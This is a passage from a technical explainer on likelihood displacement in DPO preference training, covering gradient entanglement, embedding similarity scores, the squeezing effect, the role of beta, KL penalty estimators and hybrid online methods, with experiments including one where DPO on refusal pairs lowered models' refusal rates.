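| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "No" became about 85 times less likely. The loss improved only because the probability of "Never" fell by an even larger factor. "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. The same experiment with IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin, gave similar results, so such a target does not prevent the fall.

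The experiment shows that several proposed causes are not necessary for the probability of preferred responses to fall. It used only one pair, so the fall does not require a large dataset or conflicting preferences. The responses were one token long, so the fall does not require shared text. Nor does it require limited model capacity, since an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for a single pair. The fall also occurred in base models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

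Any of these factors can still make the fall worse. Tajwar and colleagues observed that the fall grew with the number of training pairs, and Razin and colleagues prove that adding pairs can lower the probability of a chosen response even when those pairs express unrelated preferences. The high starting probabilities also limit what one can conclude about ordinary text. A token that starts at 0.99 can change substantially only by falling, whereas a typical long response starts with a tiny probability that could rise a great deal.

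### What one training step does to both responses

Yuan and colleagues derive a condition for the fall that covers any model. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the model's parameters. One small step of gradient descent on a single pair changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: s · (|g_c|² − g_c·g_r)

rejected: s · (g_c·g_r − |g_r|²),

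where s is the learning rate times beta times σ(−beta · margin). The dot product g_c·g_r is large when the parameter changes that would raise one response would also raise the other. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2, and their dot product is 1.2. The step then changes the chosen log-probability by −0.2s and the rejected one by −2.8s. The margin grows by 2.6s, which lowers the loss, even though both responses become less likely. If g_c were the longer gradient, both responses could become more likely.

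The chosen response's probability falls only if the dot product of the two gradients exceeds |g_c|², which requires the rejected response's gradient to be longer than the chosen one's. Yuan and colleagues report that it often is. The softmax may explain this, because an unlikely token's log-probability has a longer gradient. With two possible tokens, the gradient with respect to their scores has length 0.14 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.40 for a token with probability 0.01. DPO therefore tends to lengthen the rejected response's gradient as it makes that response less likely. This may be why the probabilities of chosen responses often rise before they fall.

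Yang and colleagues computed the dot products for DPO-Shift, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B before DPO. The product was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs in UltraFeedback, so coupling is widespread. But the probability of the chosen response falls only when the product exceeds |g_c|², and the share of pairs in which it did must be smaller.

The condition specifies when a step lowers the probability of the chosen response, but not why the two gradients point the same way. Similar text and similar internal representations are both possible reasons, and both can contribute at once.

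### Pairs that are near-copies

When the preferred response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The two contexts are so similar that each update also changes the word's probability in the other. If the lowering effect is stronger, "sentiment" becomes less likely in both responses.

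Yuan and colleagues analyse this case in a simplified model, using an assumption from Pal and colleagues that the shared text is at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one. The probabilities of tokens before the differing word do not change. Suppose a shared token after it has probability 0.6 in the chosen response and 0.3 in the rejected one, with only one alternative token in each case. The upward push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the downward push to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If both pushes act on the same scores, the token's log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.24 times the step size. The chosen word's own log-probability rises, by the full step size if the chosen and rejected words are equally likely at that position. In that case, five shared tokens like this one are enough to make the whole chosen response less likely.

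They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answer was only "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, its probability fell, and it fell further when the continuation was longer. As predicted, the cosine similarity of the gradients was negative for single-token answers. It was positive when the answers shared text, and increased with the length of that text.

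The single-token result need not contradict the Yes-and-No experiment, in which the chosen token's probability fell, because the two experiments used different models, words and starting probabilities. Together they show that the probability of a preferred one-token answer can rise or fall.

Preference datasets contain pairs of nearly identical responses. Yang and colleagues quote a pair from UltraFeedback in which both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and only the chosen one adds that Dan is the protagonist. In their other example, both responses are "Female". That pair cannot cause displacement on its own, because its two log-ratios are identical, which makes the gradient zero.

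But nearly identical responses don't seem to explain the fall in typical data. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, and the few declines were minor. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points out that several papers attribute the fall to similar responses but measure similarity in different ways, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

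### Similar embeddings

Razin and colleagues measure similarity using the model's internal vectors. A language model turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, called its unembedding. The token's score in the softmax is the dot product of the two vectors. Training changes both kinds of vector.

A small example shows how this can lower the probability of a preferred token. Suppose that No, Never and Yes differ along one direction, negation, with unembeddings of 2, 3 and −2. Fixed biases make their starting probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and training can move only the hidden embedding. To favour No over Never, training moves it along the difference between their unembeddings, 2 − 3 = −1, toward less negation. One unit of movement lowers the score of No by 2 and the score of Never by 3, but raises the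 score of Yes by 2. The probabilities become 0.235, 0.010 and 0.755. After two units, No is at 0.006 and Yes at 0.994. The margin of No over Never has grown steadily by 2, so the loss has kept improving.

The general result covers one pair of single-token responses and treats every embedding as freely trainable. With W for an unembedding, c for the chosen token and r for the rejected one, the log-probability of the chosen token changes at a rate proportional to

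m − (1 − p(c) + p(r)) · (W_c·W_r) − (sum over other tokens z of p(z) · W_z·(W_c − W_r)).

The term m is never negative and raises the log-probability of the chosen token. The dot product of the two unembeddings lowers it when they are similar. The last term lowers it when other likely tokens lie in the direction from the rejected token to the chosen one, as Yes does in the example. In that example, m is 1.5, the dot-product term is 1.5 and the term for Yes is 0.1, so the log-probability of No starts to fall at a rate of 0.1.

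With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_c·H_r − |H_c|².

The score is positive when H_r extends further in the direction of H_c than H_c itself does, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. It has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients, and takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass through the data. The exact expression gives each pair of positions its own coefficient. The score approximates it by replacing all the coefficients with one, though only about 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets tested.

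The approximation works well in practice. The researchers trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five points in the CHES ranking. In every model, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Results were similar with IPO and on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. Neither edit distance nor the dot product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings predicted the fall.

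The score tends to rise with the length of the rejected response, because over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B were positive on this dataset. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the comparison with edit distance and last embeddings does not show how well length alone would have predicted the fall. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalized version of the score when they filter safety data.

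### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland ask where the probability goes when every response they track becomes less likely. They argue that lowering an unlikely token's probability moves probability to the token that is already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

The fall follows from the softmax. When a gradient step of size 1 lowers the rejected token's probability, that token's score falls by 1 minus its probability before the step, and every other token's score rises by that other token's probability before the step. Tokens that are already likely therefore gain the most. The table shows one such step for a vocabulary of four tokens, where A starts as the most likely.

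| Step | A (most likely) | B (chosen) | C | D (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Push D down | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Push A down instead | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Push B up and D down | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008, but A's probability rises by 0.103, and nearly all of that comes from B and C. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely. Pushing down A, a likely token, makes all the others more likely.

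To look for squeezing in real models, Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probabilities of 14 types of response to 500 prompts, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other questions and scrambled text. In a typical run, all 14 had fallen by the end. They also summed the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, which shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated. The sum isn't the log-probability of any single text, because the preceding tokens always come from the chosen response.

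Two further results support this explanation. The probability of preferred responses fell faster when the model had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which concentrates its predictions and makes the rejected responses less likely. When that fine-tuning included the rejected responses, DPO no longer pushed down unlikely text, and the probability of the other responses fell more slowly.

However, the bottom row of the table exposes a gap. DPO pushes the chosen token up at the same time as it pushes the rejected token down, and in this example B doubles. Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the responses are single tokens and the hidden embedding is fixed. The chosen token's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

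(1 − p(c) + p(r)) · |h|²,

where h is the hidden embedding, and this is never negative. Squeezing alone therefore cannot lower the chosen token there. The hidden embedding has to move as well, as it did in the example with No and Never.

Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when they act in the same context, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. In real responses, the contexts differ once the tokens diverge, so an upward push in one context need not cancel a downward push that spills over from the other. They leave the interaction between the pushes to later work. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, lists relevant limits of the approach. The analysis mostly covers how strongly one context influences another, not how the influence changes direction, and it is less certain to apply when training substantially changes the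 model's internal features. Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to those changes.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that on Pythia-410M, the log-probabilities of both responses fall, probability concentrates on confident outputs, and losses are especially severe for text that was already unlikely. The second row of the table shows this last effect on a small scale, since C loses a larger fraction of its probability than B. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces squeezing to downward pushes that quickly enlarge the model's prediction errors in directions where the loss curves sharply. It treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon. Keeping them separate is clearer, because displacement is an observed fall in probability and squeezing is one mechanism that may contribute to it.

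### Why an ideal solution can also lower chosen responses

The explanations so far concern how training proceeds, but *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that the fall should be expected from the end result alone. The average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model is minus the forward KL, so it becomes negative as soon as the trained model differs from the reference.

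Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If the fine-tuned model reproduces their distribution, the chosen responses are like samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio then estimates minus the forward KL, so it has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference.

The researchers compared runs with and without this initial fine-tuning on Pythia 2.8B and Reddit summaries. The log-ratios of both chosen and rejected responses fell in the runs with fine-tuning. In the runs without it, there was little clear trend, and the log-ratios of chosen responses stayed above zero. The effect of longer fine-tuning in Ren and Sutherland's experiments is consistent with this result, although they attribute it to squeezing.

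A weaker version of the argument holds without fine-tuning on chosen responses. In the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and annotators prefer A to either of the others 73% of the time. The table shows the model's average log-ratios at the exact optimum of the penalized objective, assuming the reference model writes both responses in every pair.

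| Beta | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Minus the forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.66 | −0.43 |
| 0.1 | −3.15 | −5.46 | −4.31 |

The average of the chosen and rejected columns always equals minus the forward KL. The probability of chosen responses falls even though nothing has gone wrong, because "chosen" only means better than one particular alternative. About 38% of the chosen responses here are B or C, which were either compared with each other or preferred to A by an annotator in the minority. The optimal model has to lower the probability of B and C to raise that of A. The probability of chosen responses falls further when beta is smaller.

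Some displacement is therefore part of the solution that DPO is meant to find, and a falling average does not by itself show that training has failed. But the argument concerns only an average, so it can't be used to predict which responses fall. It also relies on the chosen responses resembling samples from the reference model, which may not be true if people or another model wrote them. And it can't explain why Yes fell to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B in the one-token experiment, because a model that kept Yes at 0.99 and only made No rarer would satisfy the same identity.

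### What beta does to the fall

In the formulas of Yuan and colleagues, beta appears only in the step factor s, which multiplies the changes to both responses. On a single pair, beta therefore affects how far a step lowers the chosen response's probability but not whether it falls, which depends on the lengths and directions of the gradients.

Because the push depends only on the margin, a pair with chosen and rejected log-ratios of +10 and −10 gets the same push as a pair with −40 and −60. Yet the first pair's chosen response is about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference, while the second pair's is e^40 times less likely. No value of beta pulls the second response back up. A larger beta can limit the fall only indirectly, by making the push fade at a smaller margin. This follows from the formula, and could be tested directly by varying beta and tracking the log-probabilities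 of chosen responses.

The weighting also does not protect against squeezing early in training, because every pair starts with the same weight, even if the reference model would almost never write the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), another study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to such easy negatives and finds that DPO's weighting often does not suppress their gradients enough.

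Beta also determines which pairs keep affecting training. When beta is small, pairs that the model already separates well continue to change the shared parameters, which can lower the probability of the chosen responses in other pairs.

The probability of a preferred response can fall for another reason when the response wins some comparisons and loses others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the chance the model implies, and lowers it when the true chance is lower. For a response that beats its only rival 73% of the time, the two chances are equal at a margin of 1/beta, the balance point described earlier. Beyond that margin, training lowers the response's probability even though most annotators prefer it. By itself, this rule would never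 lower the probability of a response that always wins, so the other explanations are still needed for preferred responses compared only once.

Beta also affects how to read the training curves. Researchers often plot beta times the log-ratio and label it the chosen reward. A chosen reward of −2 corresponds to a log-ratio of −20 at beta 0.1 and of −200 at beta 0.01. Two runs with identical curves can therefore differ tenfold in how much log-probability their chosen responses have lost.

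## Where does the lost probability go, and does it matter?

A model's probabilities must sum to one, so whatever probability the chosen responses lose, other responses gain. This displacement is harmless if those other responses are just as good, because nobody using the model will notice. It is harmful if they are much less preferable than the chosen one, for example because they mean the opposite. Razin and colleagues call these two cases "benign" and "catastrophic". The size of the fall in the chosen responses' probability is a poor guide to which case has occurred.

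### Spelling changes and reversals

The experiment with one prompt and one-token answers produced clear cases of both, and the largest fall in probability was harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. But after 100 training steps the lower-case token "yes" had gained 0.26 and the same word with a leading space had gained 0.69, so the model still agreed with the statement.

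When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the early gains were harmful. After five steps "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three fastest-rising tokens in all eight runs that trained stably. By step 25 the gains had moved to variants of "no" and stayed there. This later result offers limited reassurance, because these runs repeated a single pair 100 times. Preference training normally uses each pair only a few times, which is closer to the first five steps.

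The embedding analysis described earlier also predicts the largest gains for tokens whose unembeddings align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings. If the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing, their shared meaning largely cancels in that difference. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a length of 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it, so training moved the model mostly in a direction unrelated to "No".

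For longer responses, a drop in the probability of one particular text hardly matters. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10^−30, so losing all of it frees almost no probability for other responses. The loss can do harm only if a whole class of similar responses, such as all the ways of declining a request, loses probability together.

### Training a model to refuse

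Razin and colleagues tested for this kind of harm with 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They set aside 15% for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most such requests, each wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. When both responses were the same type, a reward model picked the better one, though picking at random led to similar results. Each model then trained on its own pairs for one epoch at beta 0.1, or about a dozen updates.

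On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result, because no training pair ranked a non-refusal above a refusal and the training was not designed to preserve helpfulness. Before training, Llama twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but afterwards it wrote the email.

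For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. This resembles the case of "No" and "Never", because lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers the probability of other refusals, including the chosen one. The researchers also trained separately on a subset of pairs with two refusals and a subset with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had on the full dataset. The drop is less surprising for the non-refusal pairs, since their chosen responses comply with the request.

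A lower learning rate might have preserved more refusals. For each model, the researchers tried five rates and used the largest that still lowered the loss, which was fifty times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiments. But a developer who judged runs by their loss would have accepted this one.

### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

The researchers compared three ways to prevent the damage. The first keeps only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which use embeddings to measure how similar the two responses are. The second keeps all the pairs and adds a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The third replaces the data with "gold" pairs, in which human raters had labelled one response a refusal and the other a non-refusal.

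| Training | Gemma: change in chosen log-probability | Llama: change in chosen log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, by more than with the supervised term |

Filtering improved refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though only the supervised term prevented displacement altogether. Raising the probability of particular refusals is evidently not the same as making the model refuse more often. With filtering, the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability, in Gemma about three quarters as much as under plain DPO. Since the models refused more often, that probability must have gone largely to other refusals, which makes the displacement harmless.

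The comparison was fair to the supervised term, because the researchers chose its weight to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. None of the four conditions used a random 5% of the pairs, so the experiment does not separate the effect of filtering by CHES score from the effect of training on so little data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that, which is some evidence that the score matters. The gold runs used a learning rate one fifth as high as the others, which may account for part of their good result.

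As expected, filtering mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, which tended to have high scores. Pairs with one of each tended to have low scores. Replacing DPO with IPO made the chosen responses lose even more probability (73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama), and filtering again reduced the harm.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting. But their refusal setup is plausible, because any pipeline that has an already cautious model write both responses to an unsafe prompt will produce many pairs of refusals.

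### When the fall is useful

If the best response is missing from the data, a good model has to move probability away from the responses that are present. DPO can do this in the earlier three-response example from Song and colleagues, where the data compare only the first two responses and the third is the best. The three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and rewards 1, 5.5 and 10, respectively. The model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Annotators nearly always choose the second response over the first.

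Each gradient step shifts the model's two weights in the direction (−½, ½), since that is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. This lowers the score of the first response, leaves the score of the second unchanged and raises the score of the third. By the time the margin reaches m, the scores have changed by −m, 0 and +m, and the chosen response has a probability of

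1 / (1 + e^m + e^−m).

This is one third at the start and falls as soon as m is positive. The margin settles at the reward difference divided by beta, or 4.5/beta.

| | Margin | Probabilities | Average reward | Average reward if the third response is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Beta 10 | 0.45 | 0.20, 0.31, 0.49 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Beta 1 | 4.5 | 0.0001, 0.011, 0.989 | 9.9 | 0.06 |

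At beta 1 the chosen response becomes thirty times less likely, and the model is almost as good as it could be. The last column shows the result with the same data and training if the third response is worthless. The features then mislead the model, and the average reward falls nearly to zero. DPO's loss, the margin and the drop in the chosen response's probability are the same in both cases, because none of them depends on the quality of the third response.

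Useful extrapolation therefore depends on features that correlate with quality. In Song and colleagues' simulation without shared features, rewards were drawn at random between −10 and 10, so comparisons among the covered responses gave no information about the uncovered ones. Any probability that moved to the uncovered responses would yield a reward of about zero on average.

Rafailov and colleagues also studied where probability goes, using a small recurrent network that chooses one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned the network on one preferred sequence of actions, then trained it on a single preference pair containing that sequence. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability. The researchers call this incorrect extrapolation, but a single preference pair doesn't show whether the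 sequences that gained probability were worse.

### Win rate as the chosen responses fall

The same team looked for a point at which falling probabilities begin to hurt language models. They took their Pythia models trained to summarize Reddit posts and plotted win rate against the square root of the average fall in the log-probability of chosen responses, measured on held-out data. Under all three losses, the win rate rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then declined past a certain point. The curve closely resembled their plot of win rate against KL.

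They conclude that falling probabilities are not necessarily a problem and are "even necessary for improvement". The plot supports the first claim better than the second. Both the fall and the model's overall drift grew as training continued or beta shrank, and no run held one fixed while changing the other. The later decline in win rate could therefore come from drift in general. Any drift would also be expected to lower the probabilities somewhat, because these reference models had already trained on chosen responses.

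The turning point also does not carry over to tasks with longer or shorter responses, because the fall is a sum over tokens.

### Abilities absent from the preference data

Drift can also affect tasks that are not in the preference data. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) reported an early measurement in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and on MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems. They then ran one epoch of preference training on HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MATH tests competition mathematics.

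| Accuracy | Before preference training | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

After DPO training, the model could no longer solve about a quarter of the MATH problems it had solved before. The loss was slightly larger with IPO, so IPO's finite target for the margin did not protect skills outside the preference data. Over the same training, scores rose on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness that the researchers consider close to the subject of HH-RLHF.

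A second experiment in the paper suggests that the losses mainly affected what the model had recently learned. In the first experiment, DPO lowered HellaSwag accuracy in a model that had just been fine-tuned on HellaSwag data. In the second, the initial fine-tuning used the chosen responses from HH-RLHF and no HellaSwag data. DPO with the same preference data then raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3% to 82.0% and the average over all the benchmarks from 58.3% to 62.0%.

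Song and colleagues report smaller changes for a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after training its last four layers on UltraFeedback. The GSM8K score fell from 74.9% to 73.6%, while scores on four other tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations, the average fell from 8.10 to 7.75, with a larger drop on the second turn. Yet the length-controlled win rate on the single-turn AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4%. Updating only four layers probably limited the damage, and UltraFeedback covers a wider range of tasks than HH-RLHF.

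Jiang and colleagues attribute the losses in their experiments to the failure of the KL penalty. That is plausible, but they did not measure KL or vary beta, and Song and colleagues give no KL for the Llama run. A model could lose a skill through a small change that happens to affect it, or keep the skill despite a large drift in style. Measuring KL and accuracy over a range of betas would show how closely the two are linked.

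### Prompts unlike the training data

DPO can also affect answers to unfamiliar prompts differently from answers to familiar ones. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated DPO's gradient into the part that raises the probability of chosen responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. They collected the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, then calculated at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the next update would make those answers more or less likely.

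When Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback, raising the probability of the chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final answers on held-out prompts from that dataset. Lowering the probability of the rejected responses had no clear effect. On requests for help from HH-RLHF, raising the chosen responses moved the model toward its final answers early in training, while lowering the rejected ones moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar transition.

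Late in training, the push away from rejected responses largely determines how the model answers unfamiliar prompts, and no annotator has judged the responses it favours. Wang and colleagues caution that this does not by itself make performance better or worse, and it may even help DPO generalize. The result also limits the squeezing explanation of displacement. If lowering rejected responses steadily moved probability toward the answers the model ends up giving, this part of the gradient should have favoured those answers from the start.

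### Checking for harm

Developers can check directly by sampling responses before and after training and comparing how often each kind of behaviour occurs. In the refusal experiment, 50 prompts would have been enough, because Llama's refusal rate fell by 41 percentage points and a sample of that size leaves each rate uncertain by 6 or 7 points. Smaller losses require larger samples. A developer needs at least several hundred problems to distinguish a drop like the one on GSM8K from chance.

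Sampling at several checkpoints is useful because win rates can peak partway through a run, and "Yes" rose and fell within 25 steps in OLMo-1B. Some prompts should come from outside the preference data, including tasks the model learned shortly before preference training.

A fall in the log-probability of chosen responses can be a warning sign of harm, but it is not proof. In the refusal runs, this log-probability fell whenever refusals decreased, but in the filtered runs it fell sharply while refusals increased. The DPO loss and the margin are even less useful because they improve in both harmless and harmful runs.

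Developers can also check the data before training by counting the pairs in which both responses do the same thing. In data meant to teach refusal, a high share of pairs with two refusals is a reason to filter the data or collect responses that differ more.

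## How does beta work when the penalty uses the model's own samples?

Offline DPO cannot react when the trained model starts to favour a response that is missing from the training pairs. Training on the model's own samples can, because a response that becomes common soon appears in those samples. But people call several different methods "online", and beta works differently in each.

| Method | What beta multiplies | Where the responses come from | What pulls back an overproduced response |
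|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The log-ratio subtracted from the reward | The current model | A below-average reward after the penalty |
| Online DPO, no separate penalty | The margin | The current model, with a judge picking the better of two | Winning less often than its margin implies |
| Offline DPO with an online KL term | The margin (a second coefficient, lambda, multiplies the KL) | A fixed dataset for the pairs, the current model for the KL | The KL term |

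Suppose the reference model writes response C once in a million times, and the trained model now writes it half the time. C's log-ratio is log(500,000), or 13.1. All other responses, grouped as a single response B, have fallen in probability from almost 1 to 0.5, so B's log-ratio is −0.7. The margin of C over B is 13.8.

In reinforcement learning at beta 0.1, C keeps its share of the probability only if its reward exceeds B's by 1.38, which is beta times the margin. If the difference is smaller, the next updates make C less likely. The usual implementation, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtracts beta times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response.

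Online DPO has the same threshold, expressed as a preference rate. At beta 0.1, a margin of 13.8 implies that the judge prefers C to B 80% of the time. If the judge prefers C less often, the sampled pairs push the margin down on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1.38, so the two methods agree.

They disagree when the judge is a reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response. C then wins every comparison with B, even if its reward is only 0.01 higher, and no pair lowers C's probability. Training slows only because the model eventually writes C twice for most prompts, and a pair of identical responses has no gradient. Fresh samples therefore don't stop the penalty from fading when preferences are nearly certain, but drawing each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability would.

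With offline DPO and an online KL term, response C never appears in the preference pairs, so no reward offsets the KL penalty. The KL term lowers C's probability regardless of its quality.

### From a measured distance to a pull

The same beta can also restrain a model differently in two reinforcement learning programs. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), classic RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adds it to the loss. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

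A penalty in the loss needs a differentiable formula. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the common ones, which use a, a sampled token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. The last two columns below come from differentiating each formula with the samples held fixed. In them, g is the gradient of the token's log-probability.

| Estimator | Formula | Gradient | Average gradient over the model's own samples |
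|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log a | g | zero |
| k2 | (log a)²/2 | log a · g | that of reverse KL |
| k3 | 1/a + log a − 1 | (1 − 1/a) · g | that of forward KL |

Both k1 and k3 average to the reverse KL, so either can measure drift. However, adding k1 to the loss has no effect on average at any beta. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) warns that differentiating a log-ratio on fixed samples does not generally give the gradient of the KL. Subtracting k1 from the reward avoids this problem because the reward multiplies g.

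DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used k3. The pull of k3 on an overproduced token is never more than 1, while the pull of k2 grows with the log-ratio. For a token that has become 1,000 times more likely than under the reference model, the pull is 0.999 with k3 and 6.9 with k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) chose k2 for its correct gradient and its stability on long sequences. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept k3 but weighted each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it, which makes the gradient unbiased.

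### A limit on drift

When the penalty does work as intended, it puts a ceiling on drift. The reference model is itself a candidate solution, with a KL of zero, so the best model must score at least as well on the penalized objective:

(average reward of p) − beta × KL ≥ (average reward of ref).

Rearranging gives

KL ≤ (gain in average reward) / beta.

If every reward lies between −R and R, the gain in average reward over the reference is at most 2R, and the reverse KL is at most 2R/beta. Song and colleagues prove the same limit from the formula for the optimal model. The argument from the reward gain is shorter and also applies to any checkpoint that beats the reference on the penalized objective, even if training has not converged.

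With R at 5, the limit is 100 nats per response at a beta of 0.1 and 1,000 at a beta of 0.01. The reinforcement learning runs in the original DPO paper had targets of 3 to 12 nats, so the limit is too loose to show much about how far ordinary training drifts.

The general limit can nearly be reached in the worst case, though. Suppose one response has a reward of 5, all the others have −5, and the reference writes the good one with probability 4 × 10^−42. At beta 0.1, the optimal model writes it 99% of the time, and the reverse KL is about 94. The general limit must hold even when the reward favours a response that the reference would almost never write.

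The first form of the inequality is more useful in practice. If the average reward has risen by 1 at beta 0.1, the KL can be at most 10. A higher measured value means the model scores worse than the reference on the penalized objective.

This limit on drift depends on the reward being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would fail as DPO does if the reward for an unseen response could grow indefinitely. But developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, while DPO's implied reward has no comparable safeguard.

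### Adding an online penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues add the missing penalty to DPO and call the result hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of preference pairs from the dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Have the current model write new responses to prompts from the dataset.
3. Multiply the log-probability of each new response by its log-ratio, treating the log-ratio as a constant. The gradient of this product is, on average, that of the reverse KL.
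4. Update the model on the DPO loss plus lambda times the result.

The new responses don't need labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. Song and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, training for one epoch with beta at 0.05 and lambda at 0.0001. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
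|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

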